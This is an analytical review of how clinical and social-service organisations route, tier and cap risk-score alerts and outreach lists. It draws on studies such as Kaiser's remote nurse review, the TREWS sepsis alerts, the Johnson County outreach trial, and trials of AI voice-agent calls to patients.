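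Ward staff therefore do not see the raw scores and do little of the sorting. There are many alerts to sort out, since at hospitals that had not yet started the programme, 21% of the patients who would have triggered an alert went to intensive care and 14% died in hospital, so around two-thirds or more did neither. But Escobar does not report how many alerts the remote nurses dropped after reading the chart. If they passed on nearly all of them, they added information and made sure someone acted, but hardly reduced the number of alerts.

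At hospitals running the programme, 15.8% of patients died within 30 days of an alert, compared with 20.4% of patients who would have triggered an alert at hospitals that had not yet started the programme. After adjustment, mortality was 16% lower (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%), or about one fewer death for every 26 patients with an alert. Patients who never triggered an alert did no worse, which suggests that staff did not neglect them.

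The hospitals started the programme at different times, but only the order of the first three was random, and those three supplied nearly half of the hospital stays in the programme group. Patients in that group were also admitted later, on average, and mortality may have been falling anyway, though Escobar adjusted for trends over time. Escobar found no consistent change in treatments, in how often staff measured vital signs or in patients' wishes about resuscitation, so it is unclear how the programme reduced deaths, if it did. Escobar also cannot rule out a wider change in the hospitals' culture.

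Escobar cites a randomised trial in which showing clinicians automated warnings of deterioration shortened hospital stays but did not change deaths or admissions to intensive care. Besides routing its alerts better, the Kaiser programme included emergency teams, palliative care and regular checks on what staff did, so an organisation that copied only the remote nurses should not expect 16% fewer deaths.

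### What the reviewers cost

Escobar doesn't report the financial cost, but keeping one remote nurse on duty around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five full-time nurses. Paulson and colleagues report about 16,000 alerts a year across 21 hospitals, which would give the nurse on duty an average of 33 minutes for each alert. Alerts arrive unevenly and follow-up also takes time, so Kaiser may need more nurses.

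A single hospital with the same alert rate would get about two a day. If it hired its own reviewers and gave them no other work, it would pay for 11 or 12 hours of their time per alert. Escobar acknowledges that sharing nurses across 21 hospitals made the arrangement affordable and that many hospitals could not do the same.

The rapid-response nurses are a bigger expense. Each hospital in the programme had at least one on duty at all hours, with no patients assigned to them. Covering 21 hospitals this way takes about 100 full-time nurses, although these nurses also answer other emergencies and many hospitals already employ them.

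An outreach service can use a simple rule to decide whether a reviewer would save time. If reviewing a name takes v minutes, a wasted contact takes c minutes of a caller's time, and the reviewer removes a share s of the names, then reviewing saves time overall when

s × c > v.

If each review takes five minutes and each wasted contact takes 20, a reviewer has to remove more than a quarter of the names to save staff time. A service with fewer callers than it needs, but enough reviewers, might want a reviewer even if they remove less than that. It would also have to accept that reviewers will drop some correct alerts. A Kaiser nurse who dropped one in ten of them would lower the system's sensitivity from 49% to 44%.

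Routing also determines who is responsible for an alert. Junior doctors in Australia gave less attention to alerts sent to a whole team, and at Kaiser one nurse has to pick up each alert. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends that hospitals route alerts by role and check how the burden falls on each staff group. Otherwise, a hospital can report fewer alerts for doctors when it has only moved them to nurses.

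### A passive alert that most doctors answered

Staff sometimes respond to a passive display, despite the Vanderbilt result. One example is TREWS, the sepsis system at Johns Hopkins whose evaluation linked prompt confirmation of an alert to a lower death rate. An icon appears in the doctor's list of patients, and the doctor can open it, see why the system flagged the patient, and record whether the patient has sepsis, but the system doesn't require a response.

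Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in the preprint *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, analysed 31,591 alerts at five hospitals. A doctor or other senior clinician eventually answered 89% of them, 73% within three hours and 53% within one. At one of the hospitals, Johns Hopkins Bayview, staff in 2014 had accepted only 2% to 4% of drug interaction alerts. The 89% isn't directly comparable with that acceptance rate, because it includes alerts that clinicians rejected. Two of the researchers and their university stand to earn money from the company that licensed TREWS.

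Several differences from Vanderbilt could explain the high response. The icon stays on the list until someone responds, whereas a neurology visit ends within the hour. Several people may see the icon, and a nurse can check the alert first and pass it on. Sepsis is part of the daily work of a hospital doctor, and American hospitals have to report how they treat it. The Johns Hopkins team also trained staff, recruited supporters on the wards and sent weekly emails about how people were using the system.

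Precision is unlikely to fully explain TREWS's better record. About 25% of TREWS alerts were for patients who met the researchers' definition of sepsis, which is close to the best figure for the second version of Epic's model, although TREWS also caught more of the cases. Yet *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023. It attributes much of TREWS's advantage to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design it, but says the systems differ in too many ways to settle on one cause.

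The Johns Hopkins figures also show how well doctors judged the alerts they answered, which most studies of response leave out.

| Doctor's answer | Sepsis by the researchers' definition | No sepsis | All answered alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
| Not confirmed | 2,215 | 15,384 | 17,599 |

Doctors confirmed 71% of the alerts about patients with sepsis and 25% of the others, so they didn't accept or dismiss alerts automatically. But half of the alerts they confirmed were for patients who didn't meet the definition of sepsis. Some of these patients may have had sepsis that the definition missed. In other cases, doctors may have trusted the system too much. Henry, Adams and colleagues couldn't measure whether patients got unnecessary antibiotics.

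### Slower answers on busy days, but no worse judgement

Henry, Adams and colleagues also tested whether doctors answered TREWS alerts less often when their unit had just had an unusually high number of them. For patients with sepsis whose treatment had not yet started, doctors answered about 80% of alerts within three hours. After a high-volume day, the chance of a prompt answer was 6% lower, which would take 80% down to about 75%. Because all of these patients had sepsis, a difference in alert quality probably doesn't explain the drop.

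This modestly supports the view that a higher volume of alerts lowers response. But if alerts wore doctors down, doctors should also have wrongly dismissed more patients with sepsis, and they did not (risk ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.13). They answered promptly less often while their judgement held steady, which looks more like a shortage of time than fatigue. However, the number of new admissions made no difference to how often they answered promptly, which counts against the shortage-of-time explanation.

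Neither result provides much evidence about heavy alert volumes, because the hospitals averaged about 13 TREWS alerts a day across all their units, and a unit could count as busy with just three in a day.

Doctors who had answered a TREWS alert in the previous 30 days were 22% more likely to answer the next one promptly, and about a third less likely to dismiss an alert for a patient with sepsis. Desensitisation would produce the opposite pattern. Familiarity may have helped, or doctors who liked the system may have kept using it.

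### What clinicians said about relying on it

Clicks can't show what doctors believed, but one of the five hospitals also took part in an interview study. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) spoke to 13 doctors and seven nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months.

None of them fully understood how the model worked, and some wrongly thought it checked fixed limits as the hospital's old alert had. This didn't bother them much. They had come to trust the system by watching how it behaved with different patients, hearing colleagues or department heads recommend it, and reading about how the developers had tested it. They also valued being able to question the developers and ask for changes.

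When they disagreed with an alert, they followed their own judgement, and several pointed out that the system could not see the patient. They described it as a second pair of eyes that helped them decide whom to see next. Some worried that colleagues would stop thinking for themselves.

The developers had given up some early warning to earn this trust. At this hospital, TREWS sent an alert only after the patient showed a sign of organ damage that a doctor could check. An earlier alert might have saved time, but doctors who examined the patient and found nothing wrong could have concluded that the system was unreliable. When the researchers asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, clinicians mentioned trial evidence, or seeing a patient develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert.

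*Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of staff views, lists similar reasons for distrust, including frequent false alarms and models whose workings staff can't see. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the TREWS interviews. Perhaps clinicians care less about how a model works once they have seen it be right.

Doctors plausibly answered TREWS alerts because they trusted them, but nobody matched the interviews to the records to see whether clinicians who trusted the system more also answered more often. The 20 people interviewed had all agreed to take part and had used the system for months, so they may have been keener on it than their colleagues. Henry, Adams and colleagues infer a belief from behaviour when they explain the emergency department's high response as a form of trust.

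### Muting repeats

Every clinician in the interviews preferred TREWS to the pop-up it replaced, partly because the pop-up kept alerting them about the same patient when the diagnosis was clear. One doctor complained that it prompted him to reorder a blood test each time he opened the chart, even after he had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues report that these repeats, along with the false alarms, kept clinicians from trusting the pop-up. In New York, too, clinicians who saw more repeated reminders accepted a smaller share of reminders.

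The usual remedy for repeated alerts is to mute further alerts about a patient for some hours. In the Boston data, this made the alerts from Epic's second sepsis model less informative, apparently because it also blocked correct ones. A hospital could instead mute an alert only after someone has answered it, and lift the mute if the patient's risk rises sharply. For example, a doctor who dismisses an alert at a risk of 10% would get no more alerts about that patient unless the risk passed 20%, so she would not be alerted again about a risk she had already considered. TREWS offers something similar, letting doctors pause an alert until more information comes in.

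### Sorting alerts by severity

With severity tiers, a service uses pop-ups only for the most serious alerts, shows the middle group passively and drops the rest. In the example of 10,000 clients, it could use pop-ups for the 100 people with the highest scores and a passive display for the next 400. The table applies the Vanderbilt response rates of 42% for pop-ups and 4% for passive displays, on the assumption that these rates don't depend on a person's risk or the number of pop-ups.

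| Design | Pop-ups | People staff act on | Of whom will have the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-ups for all 500 | 500 | 210 | 42 |
| Pop-ups for the top 100, passive display for the next 400 | 100 | 58 | 19 |

The tiers cut interruptions by 80% and more than double the number of future events reached per pop-up, but staff miss more than half of the events they would otherwise have reached. If passive displays get as little attention as they did at Vanderbilt, moving someone to the passive tier is almost the same as taking them off the list.

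That matters less when the lower-tier alerts weren't affecting decisions. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, a hospital removed two types of non-critical prescribing alert, about 13,000 alerts a month, and doctors' prescribing did not change significantly. Doctors were interrupted less, but the study doesn't show that they paid more attention to the alerts that remained.

In the same study's survey, 76% of the physicians who replied found alerts helpful, 81% felt overwhelmed by the number of alerts, and 55% admitted dismissing alerts without reading them. At least three in ten must therefore have found alerts helpful and still dismissed some unread.

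### Blocking the order

A hard stop goes further than a pop-up because the user can't continue without doing what the alert requires or getting an exception. The best-known test is a 2010 randomised trial by Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. The alert all but blocked doctors from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely. Doctors dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed.

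Hard stops suit rules that are almost always right, and even this one harmed patients who were exceptions to it. Risk scores are wrong much more often. If a hospital blocked a doctor's work until she had treated every patient with a TREWS alert, she would treat about three people without sepsis for each one who had it. A milder hard stop could require her only to record a decision, which could be "no action needed". Every alert would then get an answer, but a required answer is poor evidence that the doctor has thought about the patient.

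## Does the top of the list hold the people whom outreach helps?

A workload cap makes sense only if the people above the cutoff gain more from outreach than the people below it. A risk score can't establish this, because it estimates who will have the event, not whether a phone call would prevent it. Services often assume that the people at highest risk are also the ones they can help most, an assumption that Johnson County tested.

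### Outreach to people at high, middle and low risk

In the test on past data, the top 100 names from the model that Rodolfa and colleagues chose included 82 people who returned to jail. That was 12% more than the roughly 73 found by a much simpler method, ranking people by how often they had entered jail in the past year. To reach 82 such people with the simple ranking, the county's outreach team would have had to contact at least 112 people, or at least 12 more each month.

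The researchers weren't sure that the people at the top of the list were the right ones to contact. People at the very top might have needs too great for a call and a visit to make a difference, in which case people at moderate risk would benefit more. The researchers began a trial in May 2019 to find out.

The researchers randomly divided the roughly 8,000 eligible residents into an outreach group and a control group. Each month the team received 100 names from the outreach group: 40 from the top fifth of risk scores, 40 from the middle fifth and 20 from the bottom two-fifths. The 40 names from the top fifth came from the people with the 50 highest scores in the outreach group, while the rest were random picks from their tiers. Staff phoned people first and then knocked on their doors. The researchers drew up matching lists from the control group, whose members could still get help in the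 usual ways. They compared everyone on the lists, including people the team never reached.

These are the results for the top tier over the following year.

| Outcome | Control group | Change with outreach | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a county mental health service | 16% | +10.8 points | 0.002 |
| Joined a county mental health programme | 10% | +4.5 points | 0.10 |
| Needed an ambulance | 17% | −2.9 points | 0.37 |
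| Arrested | 24% | −6.0 points | 0.10 |
| Booked into jail | 51% | −3.7 points | 0.41 |
| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 days | 0.08 |

Outreach clearly led more people to use mental health services. For every 100 people on the list, about 11 more used one, although more than 70 still didn't. The evidence that outreach kept people out of jail is much weaker, because the result is compatible with anything from a fall in jail bookings of about 12 points to a rise of about 5. To detect a fall of 3.7 points with the usual 80% power, a trial would need about 2,900 people in each group, over ten times as many as the top tier had.

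The estimates for arrests and jail days also look too large for the services alone to explain. If six fewer people in every 100 were arrested because 11 more used a service, then more than half of those 11 must have avoided an arrest that year. Yet only about a quarter of the control group was arrested. Outreach may have helped in ways that don't appear in the county's records, since staff sometimes referred people to other providers, but chance probably inflated the estimates too.

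In the lower tiers, service use also rose, but the effects on arrests, bookings and jail days were small and went in different directions. Rodolfa and colleagues conclude that outreach worked best for the people at highest risk. This is the most reasonable reading of the results, but they don't report a direct test of the difference between tiers. The same underlying effect could produce an uncertain fall in arrests in one tier and no clear change in another.

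### Two sample sizes and a pandemic

The preprint gives two different sample sizes for the same period, May 2019 to January 2020. Its text reports 3,221 people, with 1,009 in the top tier, 1,475 in the middle and 737 in the bottom. Its table of group sizes adds up to 1,523, with 508, 672 and 343 in the same tiers.

The smaller figures are more believable. Nine monthly lists of 100 names, plus control lists of the same length, could include only 1,800 people, even if nobody appeared twice. The standard error for jail bookings is 4.5 points, which is about what a comparison of 508 people would produce. With 1,009 people, it would be nearer 3 points.

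Everyone's follow-up year overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, during which monthly jail bookings fell by about 40%. Staff also stopped knocking on doors and sent a letter instead. Among people who joined the trial before October 2019, and so had at least six months of follow-up before the pandemic, outreach lowered bookings by an estimated 5.4 points, compared with 1.7 points for those who joined later. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Service use rose by about the same amount in both groups (9.8 and 11.3 points), so replacing visits with letters may not have made outreach much less effective, though the pandemic changed people's needs at the same time.

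### What the trial can say about a cap of 100

The trial supports starting at the top of the list but doesn't show where to stop. Anyone who had appeared on two monthly lists was ineligible for the next year, so the team gradually moved down the list. Over nine months, the top-tier lists and their controls included about 500 people, or roughly the top 6% of eligible residents. The researchers report one average effect for all of them. The next people the team contacted were in the middle fifth, which begins at about rank 3,200.

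A manager deciding whether to extend a monthly list from 100 names to 200 needs to know whether the second hundred would benefit. The trial either combined those people with the top 100 or didn't contact them. Rodolfa and colleagues acknowledge that the tiers could have covered a more gradual decline in risk. A service could learn more about people near its cutoff by always calling the first 80 names and choosing the other 20 at random from ranks 81 to 200. Its list would be slightly less precise each month, but after a few years it would have a fair comparison between people near the cutoff who were called and those who weren't.

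The trial also couldn't test whether staff trusted the scores, because the researchers didn't tell staff anyone's tier or rank. Withholding this information was a good way to measure the effect of outreach, since staff couldn't try harder with people they knew to be at high risk. In ordinary use, staff would probably know that a name came from the top of a list, which could change how they treat that person.

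### Ranking by risk and ranking by benefit

The benefit of a call to one person is

benefit = risk without the call − risk with the call.

Liu and colleagues point out that a risk ranking uses only the first of these two quantities. A ranking by benefit uses both, so the two rankings can disagree. They do in this version of the earlier example of 10,000 clients, which again uses invented numbers.

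| Group | Risk without a call | Risk with a call | Events prevented by 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 40% | 36% | 4 |
| Next 400 | 15% | 9% | 6 |

A team that calls the 100 people with the highest risk scores might prevent four events, when calling 100 people from the next group would have prevented six. This could happen if people at the top are in crises that a phone call can't resolve, while people in the next group mostly need a reminder or an appointment.

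Ranking people by risk and ranking them by benefit give the same order if a call prevents the same share of events in everyone. If that share is a quarter, 100 calls prevent ten events in the top group and about four in the next. The top group's risk is about 2.7 times as high, so calling the next group prevents more events only if the share prevented there is more than about 2.7 times as large. In the table, it is four times as large (40% against 10%). Risk is therefore a reasonable guide to benefit unless the people at highest risk are much harder to help.

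Services usually rank by risk because it is easier to estimate than benefit. A model can learn risk from old records, but nobody can observe the same person both with and without being called. To estimate benefit, researchers have to compare similar people who did and didn't get a call, ideally in a randomised trial. In ordinary records, calls can look harmful if caseworkers mostly call people who are already in trouble, because those people tend to do worse than the others anyway.

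Past help can also distort a risk score. Liu and colleagues warn that a model trained on records from people who received help and people who didn't will be unreliable when the help changes. If outreach keeps people at the top of the list out of jail, a new model trained on those results could wrongly rate similar people as low-risk and drop them from the list.

The same score can also guide decisions with very different effects. Liu and colleagues describe American courts that use a person's risk of missing a court date or committing a new crime to decide on both pretrial detention and supervised release. Supervision might mean an electronic tag or support from a counsellor. Some people do better with support, but closer surveillance can also catch more people breaking the conditions of their release, and a high score doesn't show which of these will happen.

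There are still moral reasons to rank by risk. Some people think a service should help those in the worst position first, even if it prevents fewer events overall. Liu and colleagues accept this as a legitimate aim but want services to state it openly, so that others can debate whether it justifies preventing fewer events.

### Five trials that compare the two rankings

Sharma and Wilder (2025), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, compared the two rankings using data from five randomised trials. The trials tested grants to very poor households in India, job training in the United States, small classes in Tennessee schools, acupuncture for chronic headaches and a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery. For each trial, they used the control group to model how badly each person would do without help, and built a second model of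 how much each person would gain from it. They then compared the average gain among the people at the top of each ranking.

In four of the five trials, people at higher risk seemed to gain more on average, while the job training trial showed no clear relationship between risk and gain. But the estimates were very uncertain, and people with similar risk differed widely in how much they gained. Choosing people by risk tended to do better than choosing at random, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped in every trial.

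Ranking by estimated benefit clearly beat ranking by risk in only one trial, which tested small classes. It may also have done better in the job training trial, but the ranges overlapped. In the other three trials, it was hard to tell which ranking did better, probably because the trials had too few people or too little information about them to predict who would benefit.

The researchers also simulated a much better model by ranking people on figures that included their actual trial outcomes. Ranking by benefit then won easily in all five trials. This comparison favours ranking by benefit too much, because a person's outcome depends partly on luck that no model could predict. It suggests how much a service might gain if it knew who benefits, which doesn't establish what it could gain in practice.

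In these simulations, ranking by benefit usually still did better than ranking by risk when the researchers removed up to 40% of the data in a way that biased the estimates, or when they gave moderately more weight to people at high risk. Where ranking by benefit did better, a policymaker would typically have to value a gain for someone at the 75th percentile of risk about 4.5 times as much as the same gain for someone at the 25th before preferring to rank by risk. With realistic models, though, ranking by risk did at least as well for the Indian grants and the sore throats, even without extra weight on people at high risk.

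None of the five trials involved calling people from a list, so the results may not apply to outreach. They do suggest that a county with data like Johnson County's should keep ranking by risk for now. Johnson County's trial had about 500 people in the top tier and couldn't precisely estimate the average effect on jail bookings, so it would be even less able to show which of those people gained most.

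### Better predictions or more callers

A service with some money to spend could improve its model or hire another caller. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares these choices with a mathematical model. A service can help a share α of the population and picks the people with the highest predicted benefit. Benefits follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and γ is the correlation between predicted and actual benefit. The total benefit, per person in the population, is

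αμ + γσφ(z),

where z is the cutoff that leaves a share α of a standard normal curve above it, and φ(z) is the height of the curve there. The αμ part is what the service would achieve if it chose people at random, and the rest is what prediction adds.

Suppose a team can call 1% of clients, the correlation is 0.2 (so the model explains 4% of the variation in benefit), and the average benefit across all clients is close to zero. The formula then gives these results.

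| Change | Increase in total benefit |
|---|---|
| Call 2% of clients instead of 1% | 82% |
| Raise the correlation from 0.20 to 0.21 | 5% |
| Raise the correlation from 0.20 to 0.40 | 100% |

Perdomo's main result compares the gain from more capacity with the gain from an equal-sized improvement in prediction. When capacity is small, the ratio of the first to the second is roughly γ/α, which here is 0.2/0.01 = 20, though the exact figure from the first two rows is about 16. The ratio grows as capacity shrinks. The service should therefore hire more callers unless reaching another 1% of clients costs more than 16 times as much as raising the correlation by 0.01. If people either benefit or don't, Perdomo's model usually favours extra capacity even more.

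Perdomo concludes that when capacity is very limited, expanding it helps far more than improving prediction. But the comparison is uneven, because going from 1% to 2% of clients means doubling the team, while going from 0.20 to 0.21 improves the correlation by only 5%. If the service instead increased each by 10%, capacity would add about 9% to the total benefit and prediction about 10%. So the model doesn't show that hiring is always the better choice, but managers can use it to compare the two once they know the costs.

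In practice, doubling the correlation may be impossible at any price, and the cost of trying is harder to estimate than another caller's salary. Perdomo notes that government databases often already cover plenty of people, so improving a prediction usually means learning more about each person through surveys or tests, which cost money and intrude on privacy.

The model also assumes that the help benefits most people and harms few. That seems reasonable for an offer of mental health care but less so for an invasive medical test. It also assumes that the service can predict benefit directly. A service that ranks by risk will gain less from more accurate predictions if they improve only for people it can't help.

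### Finding the long-term unemployed in Germany

In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) study a service that wants to find the people in greatest need, whether or not they would gain the most from its help. The paper measures success as the share of those people whom the service screens, which is the model's sensitivity at a given capacity.

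In one mathematical model of outreach, a small increase in capacity usually finds more people in need than an equal increase in the share of variation that the predictive model explains. Better prediction finds more only when the predictive model explains almost none or almost all of the variation. By this analysis, a service should start with a basic predictive model, then expand its capacity, and refine the model only when it can already reach nearly everyone in need.

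They checked this against records of 274,515 German jobseekers. A model trained on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011 predicted how long people would stay unemployed in 2015. It explained 15% of the variation, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. About 15% of spells of unemployment were long-term, which in Germany means more than a year. The table applies their results to 1,000 new jobseekers, of whom 150 would be out of work for more than a year.

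| Jobseekers screened | Long-term unemployed found | Share of all 150 | Precision among those added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42 | 28% | 42% |
| 250 | 84 | 56% | 28% |
| 400 | about 113 | 75% | 19% |

An office with 150 places could serve everyone who needed one if its model were perfect. With the real model, it has to screen about 400 people to find three-quarters of them. The last 150 people it adds are only slightly more likely than average to stay unemployed for a year, so the extra staff would spend much of their time with people who would have found work anyway. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues don't count this as a harm, but a service should account for the staff time.

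A perfect model would find 100 long-term unemployed people with 100 places, more than the real model finds with 250. Better prediction could therefore help a great deal in principle, but no one knows how to build a model that good, and the improvements available are small. The researchers compared their model with a simple decision tree that fits on a sheet of paper, and using the tree reduced the share of people found by only 1% to 8%. An office could make up the difference by screening a few more people. Johnson County could likewise have made up for using a simpler model with about a dozen extra contacts a month.

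Neither paper argues that services should stop using predictions. Mashiat and colleagues compared two methods for canvassers trying to prevent evictions, which were visiting a list of high-risk properties and knocking on every door in the neighbourhoods with the most high-risk properties. After including the cost of travelling between areas and of visiting people who don't need help, they found that individual lists reached considerably more high-risk households. Earlier work by Shirali, Abebe and Hardt had suggested that targeting whole areas is usually better, especially when inequality between areas is high or the budget is small, but their model left out these costs. The lists did better even in St. Louis, one of the most segregated cities in the United States.

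### Letting a machine make the calls

Automated calls could change this comparison by making extra contacts very cheap. Older systems play recorded messages and respond to simple answers. Newer ones, often called AI voice agents, use a large language model to hold a conversation. In *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine*, Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar (2025) argue that these systems could let health services reach far more patients than their staff can. This prediction is plausible, but the evidence so far is mostly about reaching people.

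The clearest success involves a simple task, reminding patients of their appointments. *Automated Calls Added to SMS Reminders Reduce Missed Appointments* describes a randomised trial in which a health system added automated calls to its usual text reminders for patients whom a model rated as likely to miss an appointment. The results imply about one more completed appointment for every 53. The system then introduced the calls widely, and the improvement held across six months and more than 244,000 high-risk patients. Staff had nothing to follow up, because the patients already had appointments. The calls helped the health system use its existing capacity but didn't add appointments.

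*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a developer's account of its own voice agent, describes calls to 11,000 patients about normal mammogram results. The agent reached 46% of them and completed the conversation with 25%. The developer says the calls provided more than 350 hours of patient contact, but at the reported average of 3.3 minutes, calls with all 5,019 patients who answered would total only about 276 hours. The developer also says that after a primary care call centre added the agent, it could cover all practices instead of half. If the figures are right, the agent increased the centre's capacity to answer phones. The agent also booked more than half of the appointments made by phone, but doctors still had to see those patients.

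A study at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta is closer to outreach that creates work for staff. Over ten weeks, an AI voice agent phoned 2,000 adults, most of them 65 or older, and asked them to take their blood pressure. According to *AI Aids Seniors In Reading, Reporting Blood Pressure At Home*, the agent reached 85% of patients, and 67% of those it reached completed the call. Each reading cost 88.7% less than it would have with nurses.

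Healthcare in Europe's *Integrating technology into care* reports that a clinical team checked the lists before the agent phoned anyone. Medical Dialogues' *AI helped older adults report accurate blood pressure readings at home* adds that the agent identified patients who needed further care, which the calls couldn't provide. A fair estimate of the savings would count the time staff spent checking the lists and providing that care. The study had no control group and didn't directly compare the agent with human callers, according to *AI Voice Agents Improve Blood Pressure Reporting in Older Adults*, so the improvement in patients' blood pressure may have had other causes.

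Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, used a stronger design. They randomly assigned patients who had left hospital with an irregular heartbeat to receive AI calls or not, with four assigned to calls for every one who was not. But the study aimed to find out whether such calls are feasible, a question that comes before whether they save staff time.

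### Where the work goes next

How much automation adds depends on which part of the work it replaces. The earlier team with 100 hours a month could complete 75 cases, because each took an hour of work and about 20 minutes of trying to reach the person. If a machine made the calls and passed on the people who answered, the team could complete 100. If the machine also handled the conversations and only one person in five needed an hour with staff, the team could serve 500.

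Suppose the machine phones all 10,000 clients, reaches half of them and passes one in ten of those on to staff. Staff would get 500 people who each need an hour, five times as much work as they have time for. The service would need to cap follow-ups instead of calls.

Something similar could happen when an AI system reviews alerts. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) tested one on past readings from patients whom a clinic monitored at home. The system caught 91% of the cases that needed action, while clinicians working from prepared summaries caught 70%. A clinic that used it would find about 30% more of these cases, but staff would then have to deal with them. The researchers suggest connecting the system to a voice agent that could question patients and pass on the urgent cases, though they say this would need its own tests.

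Cheap contact also weakens the case for ranking people before contacting them. In a randomised trial of a single text message, Jeong, Hershkovich and colleagues (2026, *Automated Text Message Outreach to Increase Diabetes Screening*) found one extra person with abnormal blood sugar for every 213 messages, at $1.43 per case. At that rate, a clinic could text 10,000 patients for about $67 and find 47 cases, so choosing whom to text would hardly be worth the effort. However, patients at higher risk were not especially likely to respond, and each of the 47 would need a doctor's time, which costs far more than the messages.

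An automated service would therefore still have to choose whom its staff help, but it could choose later and with more information. For example, a client might tell a voice agent that he has just lost his home, which may not appear in the service's records for months. It is still unknown whether the people who sound most in need are also the ones staff can help most. A service could find out by having the voice agent call everyone, then randomly choosing which of the people it passes to staff get a follow-up first and which wait. It would have to exempt emergencies from the wait.
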